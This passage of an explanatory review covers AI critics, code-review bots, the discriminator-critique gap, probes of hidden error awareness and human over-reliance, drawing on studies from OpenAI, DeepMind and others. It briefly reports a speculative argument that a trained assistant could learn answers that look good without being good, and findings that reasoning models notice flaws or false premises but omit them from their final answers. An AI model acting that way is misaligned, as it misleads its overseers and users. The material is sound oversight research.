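A filter of this kind gets only the changed lines. A comment warning that the change will break a function in another file may be true and important, but nothing in those lines supports it. The filter in *OpenCodeReview* has the same restriction by design. It tries to disprove each comment without access to the reviewing model's reasoning, so that the reasoning can't influence it. According to the paper, this raises precision while preserving recall. On 200 real code changes with 1,505 expert-checked comments, the whole system reached an F1 score of up to 25%, compared with 12% for a general coding agent using the same model. At an F1 of 25%, precision and recall can't both be above 25%, so even the better system either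 missed most of the experts' points or made many that the experts had not.

Agarwal's system searched widely used software for security flaws, and he told its reviewing models to destroy each claim. Over 31 days, the system produced about 171 suspected flaws, and the reviewers eliminated about 79% of them. The projects' maintainers confirmed that some of the survivors were real vulnerabilities. But ten reviewers unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a flaw that would have let attackers decrypt messages. A fresh model instance then compiled the library, tested the claim, and found that the flaw did not exist. In another project, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw that later received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal sorted the results himself after the fact, and nobody knows how many of the other rejected claims were also real.

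### What deployed code reviewers chose

The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues built at OpenAI puts precision first. Labelers are paid to read critiques, but a programmer can turn a noisy reviewer off, and then it catches nothing. The OpenAI team accepted modestly lower recall to avoid this. It wrote down what a comment is worth to the programmer as

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

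This formula gives a bar like the one for rewards. A comment is worth posting when the chance p that it is correct satisfies

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{verification}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and catching a bug now saves two hours later. The reviewer should then post the comment if it is more than 21% likely to be right. If the comment concerns a typo and would save only five minutes, the same calculation gives a threshold of 120%, so the reviewer should not post it even when certain it is right. The harm from a false alarm is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it includes the trust programmers lose in later comments.

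The team let users adjust how readily the reviewer reports problems through written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and serious problems to sharing as many findings as possible. It also improved precision and recall together. When GPT‑5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and specific training improved it further. Running code often lets a reviewer check an uncertain finding before deciding whether to report it.

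Trębacz argues that the automated checks used as rewards in training should have the opposite priorities from deployed reviewers. No programmer has to read their alarms, so the checks can be oversensitive to catch as many errors as possible. They may also have extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed reviewer has to guess what the programmer meant. Using one model for both jobs could make it bad at both.

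Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a revision, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on code written by Codex, though it acknowledges that the two kinds of change may differ in other ways.

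An acceptance rate is a rough guide to precision. Yu and colleagues' point about busy programmers suggests that some of the ignored comments were right. But programmers often had Codex make the changes, which makes it easy to accept a comment without checking it. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports that merged code needed bug fixes less often, which is some indirect evidence about missed bugs, but it gives no figure.

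OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes an attempt to measure both missed errors and false alarms for its code-review bot. A language model lists the suggestions that the bot and human reviewers made on each change and checks which ones appear in the final code. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that programmers adopted. Recall is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. Changes on which the bot made no suggestions count as perfect precision, which is fair if the code was sound but inflates the score if the bot missed a bug.

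A larger problem with the recall figure is that it leaves out every bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed. Suppose programmers adopt six suggestions from the bot and four from human reviewers, which gives the bot a recall of 60%. If the human reviewers then stop commenting because they trust the bot, its recall rises to 100% even though it finds nothing new. OpenHands also reports that the average time to merge a change has fallen by 58% since it introduced the bot. That could mean the bot catches problems sooner, or that people now read the code less carefully.

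## Can a model explain every flaw it can detect?

Suppose a developer asks a model whether the "/safedir" function contains a flaw, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90%. When asked for a critique, the same model criticizes only how the function prints its error messages. The model has detected a problem, but its critique would not lead a labeler to the startswith() line. Some of the errors that critics fail to point out may be ones they can already detect.

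In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this by comparing how well the same model generates answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and writes critiques of the bad ones. They were most interested in the discriminator-critique gap, which is how much better a model is at detecting bad answers than at explaining what is wrong with them.

### Why a verdict alone isn't enough

A 90% probability that an answer is flawed gives a labeler nothing to check, and neither does a reward model's score. If the critic can't explain what is wrong with an insecure path check, labelers who rely on it will miss the flaw, and training won't discourage such flaws. In a discussion they call highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues argue that an assistant trained this way would learn to write answers that look good to people but aren't.

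A developer could instead train the assistant directly on the discriminator's scores. But the discriminator learns from labels too. If no labeler knows about some common type of security hole, none will mark code as flawed for containing it, and the discriminator will learn to approve such code. A critic might still describe the hole well enough for a labeler to confirm it.

Other flaws may be hard to explain at all. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. Saunders and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't address problems that a model can't put into words, and that the gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain could stay large even after much effort.

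### Choosing the best of N answers

To compare the three abilities, the researchers needed a common scale. Accuracy at spotting bad answers wouldn't work well, because better models write fewer bad answers, which changes the test. A discriminator can also score well by recognizing hard questions, without being able to tell a good answer to a question from a bad one. The researchers therefore used each ability to choose among several answers to the same question:

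- **Generator:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminator:** the model writes N answers, and the discriminator keeps the one it considers least likely to be flawed.
- **Critic:** the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person judges the critiques, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins. A false or unhelpful critique counts as the least severe.

For example, suppose the model writes two summaries of the story about King Steve, and only the first mentions that the story takes place in a video game. The critic might correctly write that the second summary leaves this out, and also write a false criticism of the first. A labeler accepts the correct criticism and rejects the false one, and so prefers the first summary. If the critic had missed the omission, the labeler would have had no reason to prefer either summary.

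One way to score each method is to compare the answer it keeps with an ordinary answer from the same model, and count how often the kept answer wins. The generator's win rate is 50% by definition. Even a perfect method can't reach 100%, because the ordinary answer is one of the N candidates. With probability 1/N it is the very answer that the method kept, which makes a tie and counts as half a win. In all other cases the perfect method wins. Its win rate is

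$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{2}=1-\frac{1}{2N}$$

Saunders and colleagues mostly used N = 2, for which the ceiling is 75%. If a method picks the better of two answers with probability q, its win rate is

$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{q}{2}$$

A small gap in win rates can reflect a large difference in ability. Suppose the discriminator picks the better answer 90% of the time and the critic does so 70% of the time. Their win rates are 70% and 60%, so a 20-point difference in ability produces a gap of only 10 points. When answers can only be right or wrong, many pairs tie, which further lowers the maximum win rate, to 62.5% with N = 2 for a model that is right half the time.

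### What the 2022 experiments found

The discriminator beat the critic on some tasks and lost to it on others.

| Task | What the critique had to point out | Better at choosing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize one aspect of a passage | Any flaw in the summary | Discriminator |
| Satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT) | A clause that the answer breaks | Discriminator |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critic |
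| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Critic |
| Answer questions about a passage (RACE, a reading test) | A wrong answer and the right one | Critic |

On summarization, the gap stayed about the same across models of five sizes. On most other tasks it may have shrunk as models grew, but on the reading test it tended to widen. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it isn't clear whether anyone can close it in general. They expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic work.

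The summarization result depends on labelers' judgments of which summaries were better, and labelers miss flaws. Another experiment avoided this problem by using pairs of summaries that labelers had written, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The largest model had to pick the honest one, either with its discriminator score or by writing critiques of both and rating how helpful its best critique of each was. The critique method improved when the model had more critiques to choose from, but it never matched the discriminator and seemed to level off below it. No person checked the critiques, and the model's helpfulness ratings may have favored valid quibbles over serious flaws.

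### Is the comparison fair?

The critic has an advantage over the discriminator because its claims are checked. In the paper's addition example, the model is asked for 505,579 + 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. The correct sum is 1,405,629, so a good critique is that the second digit should be 4. The critic has to write a critique even when the sum is right, but a program then rejects the false claim, so the critic never has to know which sums are wrong.

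Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. The checker accepts the critique of the wrong answer with probability h and the critique of the right one with probability f. If it accepts both critiques or neither, the choice is a coin flip. The chance of keeping the right answer is then

$$q=\frac{1+h-f}{2}$$

With a program as the checker, f is zero. A critic that can name the wrong digit 60% of the time would pick the right sum 80% of the time, even if it could not tell whether either sum was wrong. This probably explains why critics did better on the simple tasks. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the discriminator would also do better there if a model judged the critiques, but they didn't test this. They consider the checker's help a real benefit of involving a person.

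The same formula shows that a careless labeler can create a gap. If the labeler accepts 30% of false criticisms, the chance of keeping the right answer falls from 80% to 65%, even though the critic explains real errors just as often. Some of the gap on summarization may therefore come from labelers who believed false criticisms.

Part of the gap between labelers and the discriminator also came from showing labelers only one critique of each summary. They chose better when they could judge eight, though still not as well as the discriminator. They also chose better with all eight than with a single critique that the model had selected from eight.

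The discriminator can have an unfair advantage of its own. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. It would be right more often without having found anything wrong with the summary. A critic can't turn that guess into a valid criticism, and a labeler would not want it to.

### Bugs that the critic explains and the discriminator misses

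McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in their work on CriticGPT and found evidence against it. They trained discriminators to tell code with planted bugs from unedited code. To make the discriminators as strong as possible, they added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data and tuned the mixture. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

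McAleese and colleagues found many cases where critics succeeded and a discriminator failed, and the discriminator's scores were generally poor predictors of how well critics did. Such cases should be rare if training a discriminator brings out everything a model has learned about bugs. They tentatively concluded that a discriminator is not a sufficient measure of what a model "knows", and left the gap between discriminators and critics to future work.

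Their result also suggests that subtracting the critic's average from the discriminator's can be misleading. Suppose the discriminator flags 70 of 100 buggy programs and the critic explains the bug in 60. The difference is 10 programs, but if only 45 programs are in both groups, the discriminator flagged 25 bugs that the critic didn't explain, and the critic explained 15 that the discriminator missed.

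The 54% is hard to compare with the 2022 results, however. The researchers selected these cases because the discriminator had failed on them, and they don't report how often critics missed bugs that the discriminator was sure about. The critic also had an advantage because it had to comment on all code, buggy or not, and the checker only looked for a comment that matched the planted bug. A critic could catch 54% of the bugs this way and still be unable to tell buggy programs from sound ones.

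### Reading the model's internal state

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison between a discriminator and written critiques from the same model on the same answers. The closest work compares a model's internal state with simpler outputs than critiques, such as verdicts or confidence ratings.

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, for each word or part of a word. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. They usually report the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

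Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such probes on models solving mathematics problems. On one model with 3 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.95, while the model's own confidence ratings scored 0.67. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers call this hidden error awareness. On five small models tested with new problems, the probe's score ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

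Much of that score probably comes from recognizing hard problems. Saunders and colleagues had tried to rule this out by comparing answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison using five attempts at each of 50 problems. Wrong attempts were still scored as more suspicious on average than right attempts at the same problem, but the difference was much smaller. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this difference corresponds to an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69 for the four models tested.

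They also had the probe choose the best of N attempts, much as in the 2022 method. The 3-billion-parameter model made 12 attempts at each problem. A random pick was right 56% of the time, the probe's pick 62%, and the most common answer 75%, while a perfect selector would have reached 88%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick. So the hidden states held little usable information about which attempt was right, at least for this probe.

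Wiryadi's study of security flaws is closer to a critic's work, and its design avoids the problem of difficulty. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) used pairs of Python functions, each a vulnerable version and its fix. He trained probes on four types of weakness, including the one in the "/safedir" function, which lets a path escape its directory. He then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which programmers had fixed by changing a single function.

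The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method rated the vulnerable version as riskier than its fix. The last two columns use the probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the function had a vulnerability.

| Model | Probe | Probability of "Yes", asked directly | Probability of "Yes", after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2 | 43.8 | 57.8 |
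| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8 | 33.6 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 56.2 |

Depending on the model and the prompt, the written verdict was the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs, so a labeler who read only the verdicts would usually learn nothing about which version was safe.

The probe's lead is smaller than the contrast with the written verdicts suggests. When the models reasoned step by step first, the probe still did better on all five, but significantly so on only one. Unlike the prompted models, the probe had also trained on labeled examples, so it may have learned what vulnerable code tends to look like instead of detecting a judgment the model had already made. Fixes often add a check, so the probe could have benefited from treating longer functions as safer. The models were also small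 ones from 2024 and 2025, and Wiryadi didn't ask any of them for a critique. A model that answers "Yes" to both versions might still write a critique that identifies the actual flaw in the vulnerable one.

Other studies disagree about how much hidden states add. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested factual knowledge, and in all 12 set-ups, scores computed from hidden states were better than any computed from the model's outputs. The average advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several signals from a model's outputs, then added the hidden states. Adding them raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. On a second task, where the output signals were already nearly perfect, the gain was at most 0.004.

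Probes may also fail under conditions they weren't trained for. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained a probe on ordinary cases in which a model used software tools, then tested it on cases designed to mislead the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, three simple measures of uncertainty, such as how sure the model was of each word in its command, detected wrong actions better than the probe.

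### Errors that a model corrects or notices without saying so

Some models seem to recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one case the reasoning carried the mistake through to a total of $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. A small Qwen3 model recovered openly, in the reasoning itself, on 43% of these problems and silently on 20%, and it failed to recover on more than a third.

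The models may have recovered by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and leaving only the corrupted reasoning, and the silent recoveries continued. But models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning went wrong without a planted error, its final answer was right only about one time in nine. A planted error like 3 + 4 = 6 is probably much easier for a model to notice than one it was inclined to make.

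The researchers also calculated the difference between average hidden states from runs with a silent recovery and from normal runs. Adding this difference to a model's hidden states as it worked made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This method could improve detection without further training, but the result doesn't show that the model would explain the mistakes any better.

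A critic can also learn to detect an error before it learns to give useful advice about it. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic trained in two stages. In one example, the critic detected the error after the first stage, but its suggestion was poor and the revised answer was still wrong. After the second stage, it detected the same error and gave advice that led to a correct revision. This is a single example, and a critic can name a flaw and still suggest a poor fix.

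Sometimes a model states a flaw in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer the user sees. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that recommend products or other items object when a request rests on a false premise. Of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models, 6,625 (21%) identified the false premise in the reasoning but didn't mention it in the final answer. The rate varied widely by type of error. When the objection appears in the reasoning, a labeler who can read it can check it there, so a developer doesn't need a probe to find out what the model detected.

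## Do people find more errors with a critic's help?

A critique that identifies a real flaw helps only if a person acts on it. A labeler may check it, dismiss it as minor, or copy it without checking and stop reading. Saunders and colleagues measured the combined effect of critiques and labelers' reactions in 2022 by having labelers review summaries with and without a critic's suggestions.

The researchers chose passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those the critic had trained on, because they expected help to matter more there. Each question about a passage had three summaries. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote one honestly, and the same labeler wrote another with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Two labelers reviewed each summary, one with the critic's help and one without, and neither had read the passage before.

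All labelers had to write as many different critiques as they could, with no time limit, reading only as much of the passage as necessary. Labelers with help also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. Clicking a critique copied it into the labeler's list, where they could edit it.

Labelers with a critic's help found about 50% more flaws, and they found more in all three kinds of summary. The biggest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but they also found more major and critical flaws. Labelers working alone criticized 54% of the model's summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while labelers with help criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

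Assisted labelers copied most of the critiques they submitted from the model, and edited only 15.3% of those. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Some of that drop is to be expected, because the model had already named flaws that they would have found anyway.

### Were the extra flaws real?

A labeler who copied every suggestion would also submit more critiques, so the count alone is weak evidence that people found more errors. Saunders and colleagues could check this with the deliberately misleading summaries, because the person who wrote each one judged which critiques were valid and whether any named the planted flaw.

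| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Critiques per summary that were valid and novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The rise from 27% to 45% in the share of planted flaws found is the best evidence in the experiment, because the experimenters knew the flaws in advance. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the gain in novel critiques could be due to chance.

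The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that labelers did not copy suggestions blindly. But labelers wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39 (calculated from the number and share of valid critiques).

In an earlier round, Saunders and colleagues varied how many suggestions labelers saw. Labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. They took about six minutes on average in every case, so each reported flaw took 8.5 minutes without help and 4.8 minutes with eight suggestions. The researchers also had the model quote the text that supported each critique, with a button that scrolled to it. Labelers found no more flaws this way, but saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the words that the critique and the passage shared saved almost as much time.

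The critic helped even though labelers found its critiques substantially less helpful than those people wrote. A critic doesn't have to be better than the person it assists if it notices different things. However, the task was easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the post that announced the results, notes that people need only about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary and calls for tests on much harder work.

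### Editing a critic's draft

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied a harder task, code review. Their labelers were experienced Python programmers who took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the request was not in English or was broken.

For some reviews, the researchers filled in the form with CriticGPT's critique before the labeler started. Labelers often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The researchers give a single median time, so the study doesn't show whether starting from a draft made reviewing faster.

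Other labelers then compared the finished critiques. These are the results on code with natural errors:

| Comparison | Preferred | 69% confidence interval | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone over an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 91 |
| Person with CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 73 |

CriticGPT alone and people editing its critiques both did clearly better than people working without it. The difference between the two is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that human editing improved the critiques overall.

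People with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were rated much more comprehensive than those of people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their editing reduced the nitpicks and false alarms in CriticGPT's critiques, though people working alone still produced fewer.

We would expect this from labelers who mostly delete comments. Deleting a comment can remove a false alarm, but it can't reveal a bug that the critic missed. In the earlier example, the critic's five comments on a program identify 2.2 real flaws and raise 2.8 false alarms on average. If a labeler deletes 80% of the false comments and mistakenly deletes 10% of the true ones, about 2.0 real flaws and 0.6 false alarms remain. To get false alarms that low by itself, the critic would have to stop after two comments, which would identify only 1.5 real flaws.

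The labeler improves the trade-off in this example because they can check a claim, whereas the critic can only estimate how likely the claim is to be right. If the labeler deleted comments at random, the result would be worse than if the critic had written less.

### Reviewers look where the critic points

McAleese and colleagues didn't plant the natural errors, so they couldn't know how many the teams overlooked. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had a more complete list of errors. They planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs and asked 29 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience to review the programs.

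The programmers reviewed some programs alone, some starting from a review by ChatGPT, and the rest with a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told the programmers it was automatic, to see how people would use a much better critic. The comparison covers 24 reviews of each kind.

| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
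|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines of code that drew a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With ChatGPT's review, programmers reported about four more issues per program but found no more of the planted ones. Working alone, they found half of the planted issues. ChatGPT named 42% of them on average, so if the programmers had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. Instead, they found only about one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too.

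The table's last row suggests another reason. Programmers who started with a review mostly kept to the lines it mentioned, while those who started without one commented on many different parts of the code and noticed different things from one another.

The extra issues that came from ChatGPT were also less important. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, while the other issues averaged 1.8 when people found them on their own and 1.6 when they came from ChatGPT. In one comment, ChatGPT said that the logic of a method was sound but might benefit from explanatory comments. It missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16.

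The study is small. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from halving the odds to doubling them. ChatGPT has also improved a great deal since 2024. If a critic named 80% of the planted issues and programmers again found one in seven of the rest, they would reach about 83%, far more than they found alone. The results with the perfect review also suggest that a better critic would help. In both this study and the CriticGPT study, people with a critic found roughly as much as the critic did, so the gain depends almost entirely on the critic's quality.

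Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own comments. This would preserve the variety of what people notice, but it would save no time because the person would have to do a full review first.

### Time, preference and adoption

Programmers in that study didn't save time even with the perfect review, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews.

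*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports the same problem in randomized trials at Meta. A model wrote a code change in response to each reviewer's comment, and reviewers who could see these changes took longer. They felt responsible for checking the model's code as well as their colleague's, even when they neither accepted nor rejected it. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestion on the reviewer's screen and showed it in full only to the code's author. The model was writing fixes rather than critiques, but a conscientious reader has to check a critique too.

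Reviewers may still like getting the critic's view first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, with two versions of a review tool. One showed the AI's review upfront, and the other responded only when the programmer asked. Programmers generally preferred the first, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured preferences, which may differ from what helps people catch bugs. Tufano and colleagues warn against showing the review upfront.

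In ordinary use, programmers adopt few of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly smaller share than they adopted from people. The AI suggestions they adopted came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the human suggestions they adopted. The study didn't assign reviewers at random, so the AI agents may have commented on different kinds of change than people did. At OpenAI, a much larger share of comments (52.7%) led to changes, but that figure counts comments and not code suggestions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

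People may ignore such comments partly because they are vague. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), several ChatGPT comments that matched no human reviewer's comment were quite general and pointed only to "potential" issues.

None of these newer studies compares how many known bugs reviewers catch with and without a critic from 2025 or 2026, and no controlled experiment seems to have done so.

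### Finding flaws and choosing the better answer

In RLHF, labelers usually have to choose the better of two answers, so finding more flaws helps only if it improves that choice. Suppose one solution to the "/safedir" task uses startswith() and another resolves links and compares directory names properly. If a critic points out two real flaws in each solution's error messages, the labeler knows about four more flaws but is no better able to tell which solution is safe. Similarly, if a critic's help lowers the rating of every answer by 0.7 points, their order stays the same.

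Saunders and colleagues had started with this harder test. They asked labelers to compare answers, and treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth because they had no independent record of which answer was better. Human-written critiques significantly increased a single labeler's agreement with this panel. Model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been noise, although labelers did compare answers faster with them. The researchers dropped the test because detecting any effect took much more labeling. The test may also have underrated the critic, since exposing a flaw the whole panel had missed would have counted against the critic.

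McAleese and colleagues avoided that problem by using programming-contest questions, where a set of tests shows whether a solution works. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions in which one passed and the other failed. Labelers saw a critique of each and had 20 minutes to pick the working one, without running any code. The plotted results show a slight improvement with critiques, but it was not significant and could easily be chance.

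McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute compared with the solutions. The problems had to be hard enough that labelers couldn't easily choose, and ChatGPT rarely solved such problems, so the researchers generated many solutions and used tests to find the ones that worked. The critic had one attempt at each solution and couldn't find the bugs. Sampling many critiques, as DeepSeek did with its reports on proofs, would make it more likely that one explains the bug. But tests can't identify that critique, so a person or another model would have to find it.

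Two other things may have contributed. In the main study, labelers typically spent 50 minutes and could check a claimed bug by running the code. Here they had to reason it through in less than half the time. The critic also wrote about the working solution, where any claim of a serious bug was false. Suppose a labeler relied only on the critiques, believed the one about the failing solution 50% of the time and the one about the working solution 40% of the time, and guessed when they believed both or neither. They would pick the right solution 55% of the time.

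The critic in this test was an early version the size of GPT‑4, without the search procedure that the finished CriticGPT used. The null result is therefore weak evidence about newer critics that can run code, like OpenAI's code reviewer. It is better evidence that a critic can find more bugs in ordinary code without necessarily helping people choose correctly between two hard solutions. McAleese and colleagues expect this kind of test to become more useful as models improve, because labelers' accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, leaving plenty of room for a good critic to help.

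Studies of whether other kinds of AI help lead people to the right answer have also had mixed results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people consulting a model did better than either the model or people alone on two question-answering tests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two attempts to get the same advantage on subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. The second attempt used more committed participants, who could search the internet freely to check the model's claims. It compared a plain argument from the model with more structured help. The groups that received the extra help had no overall advantage in either attempt. The model was already highly accurate by itself, which left people little room to improve on it.

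People did better when the model was often wrong. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a small model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model had answered 46.09% correctly, and the people who critiqued its answers were right 53.12% of the time. Others judged the model's own critiques and were right 56.25% of the time, compared with 47.66% for the critiques themselves. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, which suggests that the gaps are only 9 and 11 answers. The results also don't isolate what a critique added, because they compare people with the model whose work they were checking. But people who answered the questions from scratch were less accurate than the model, so people seem to have done better by checking its work than by working alone.

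## When do people trust a critic too much?

People over-rely on an AI when they accept a wrong claim that they would have judged better alone. For example, a critic might falsely warn that a file-access function has a security hole, leading a labeler who would have approved the function to mark it down. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, such as dismissing the critic's correct warning about the startswith() flaw as a quibble. People can also over-rely on a critic by assuming that a line without a comment is sound.

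An average gain in accuracy mixes these effects together. To separate them, researchers split the items by whether the AI was right. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, and its help changes people's accuracy by Δ_right on those items and by Δ_wrong on the others, the overall change is

$$\Delta=a\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose an AI's help raises people's accuracy by 15 points where the AI is right and lowers it by 15 points where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, average accuracy doesn't change. If the AI is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises by 12 points and the help looks like a success. People are equally bad at catching the AI's mistakes in both cases, so a better AI makes over-reliance harder to see in the average.

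### Nine ways to show a fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this split for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. They also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro that divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

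The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Paid participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, about 15% of the set, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest therefore raises overall accuracy by about 0.15 × 10.8, or 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

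Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI's help could further improve people's accuracy on those 280 sentences. Each group saw a different part of the AI's output, except one group that saw none. The table shows the accuracy of individual participants, or the direction of the change where the paper gives no figure.

| What participants saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
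| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotes and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
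| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% figure follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. That accuracy is 2.5 points higher than the unassisted group's, a difference that could be due to chance. It combines a gain of about 15 points where the AI was right with a loss of about 16 points where it was wrong.

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of assistance that both helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They were also the only form that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The quotes may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they split cases by the AI's final verdict, so a case with good evidence but a wrong verdict counts as an AI failure.

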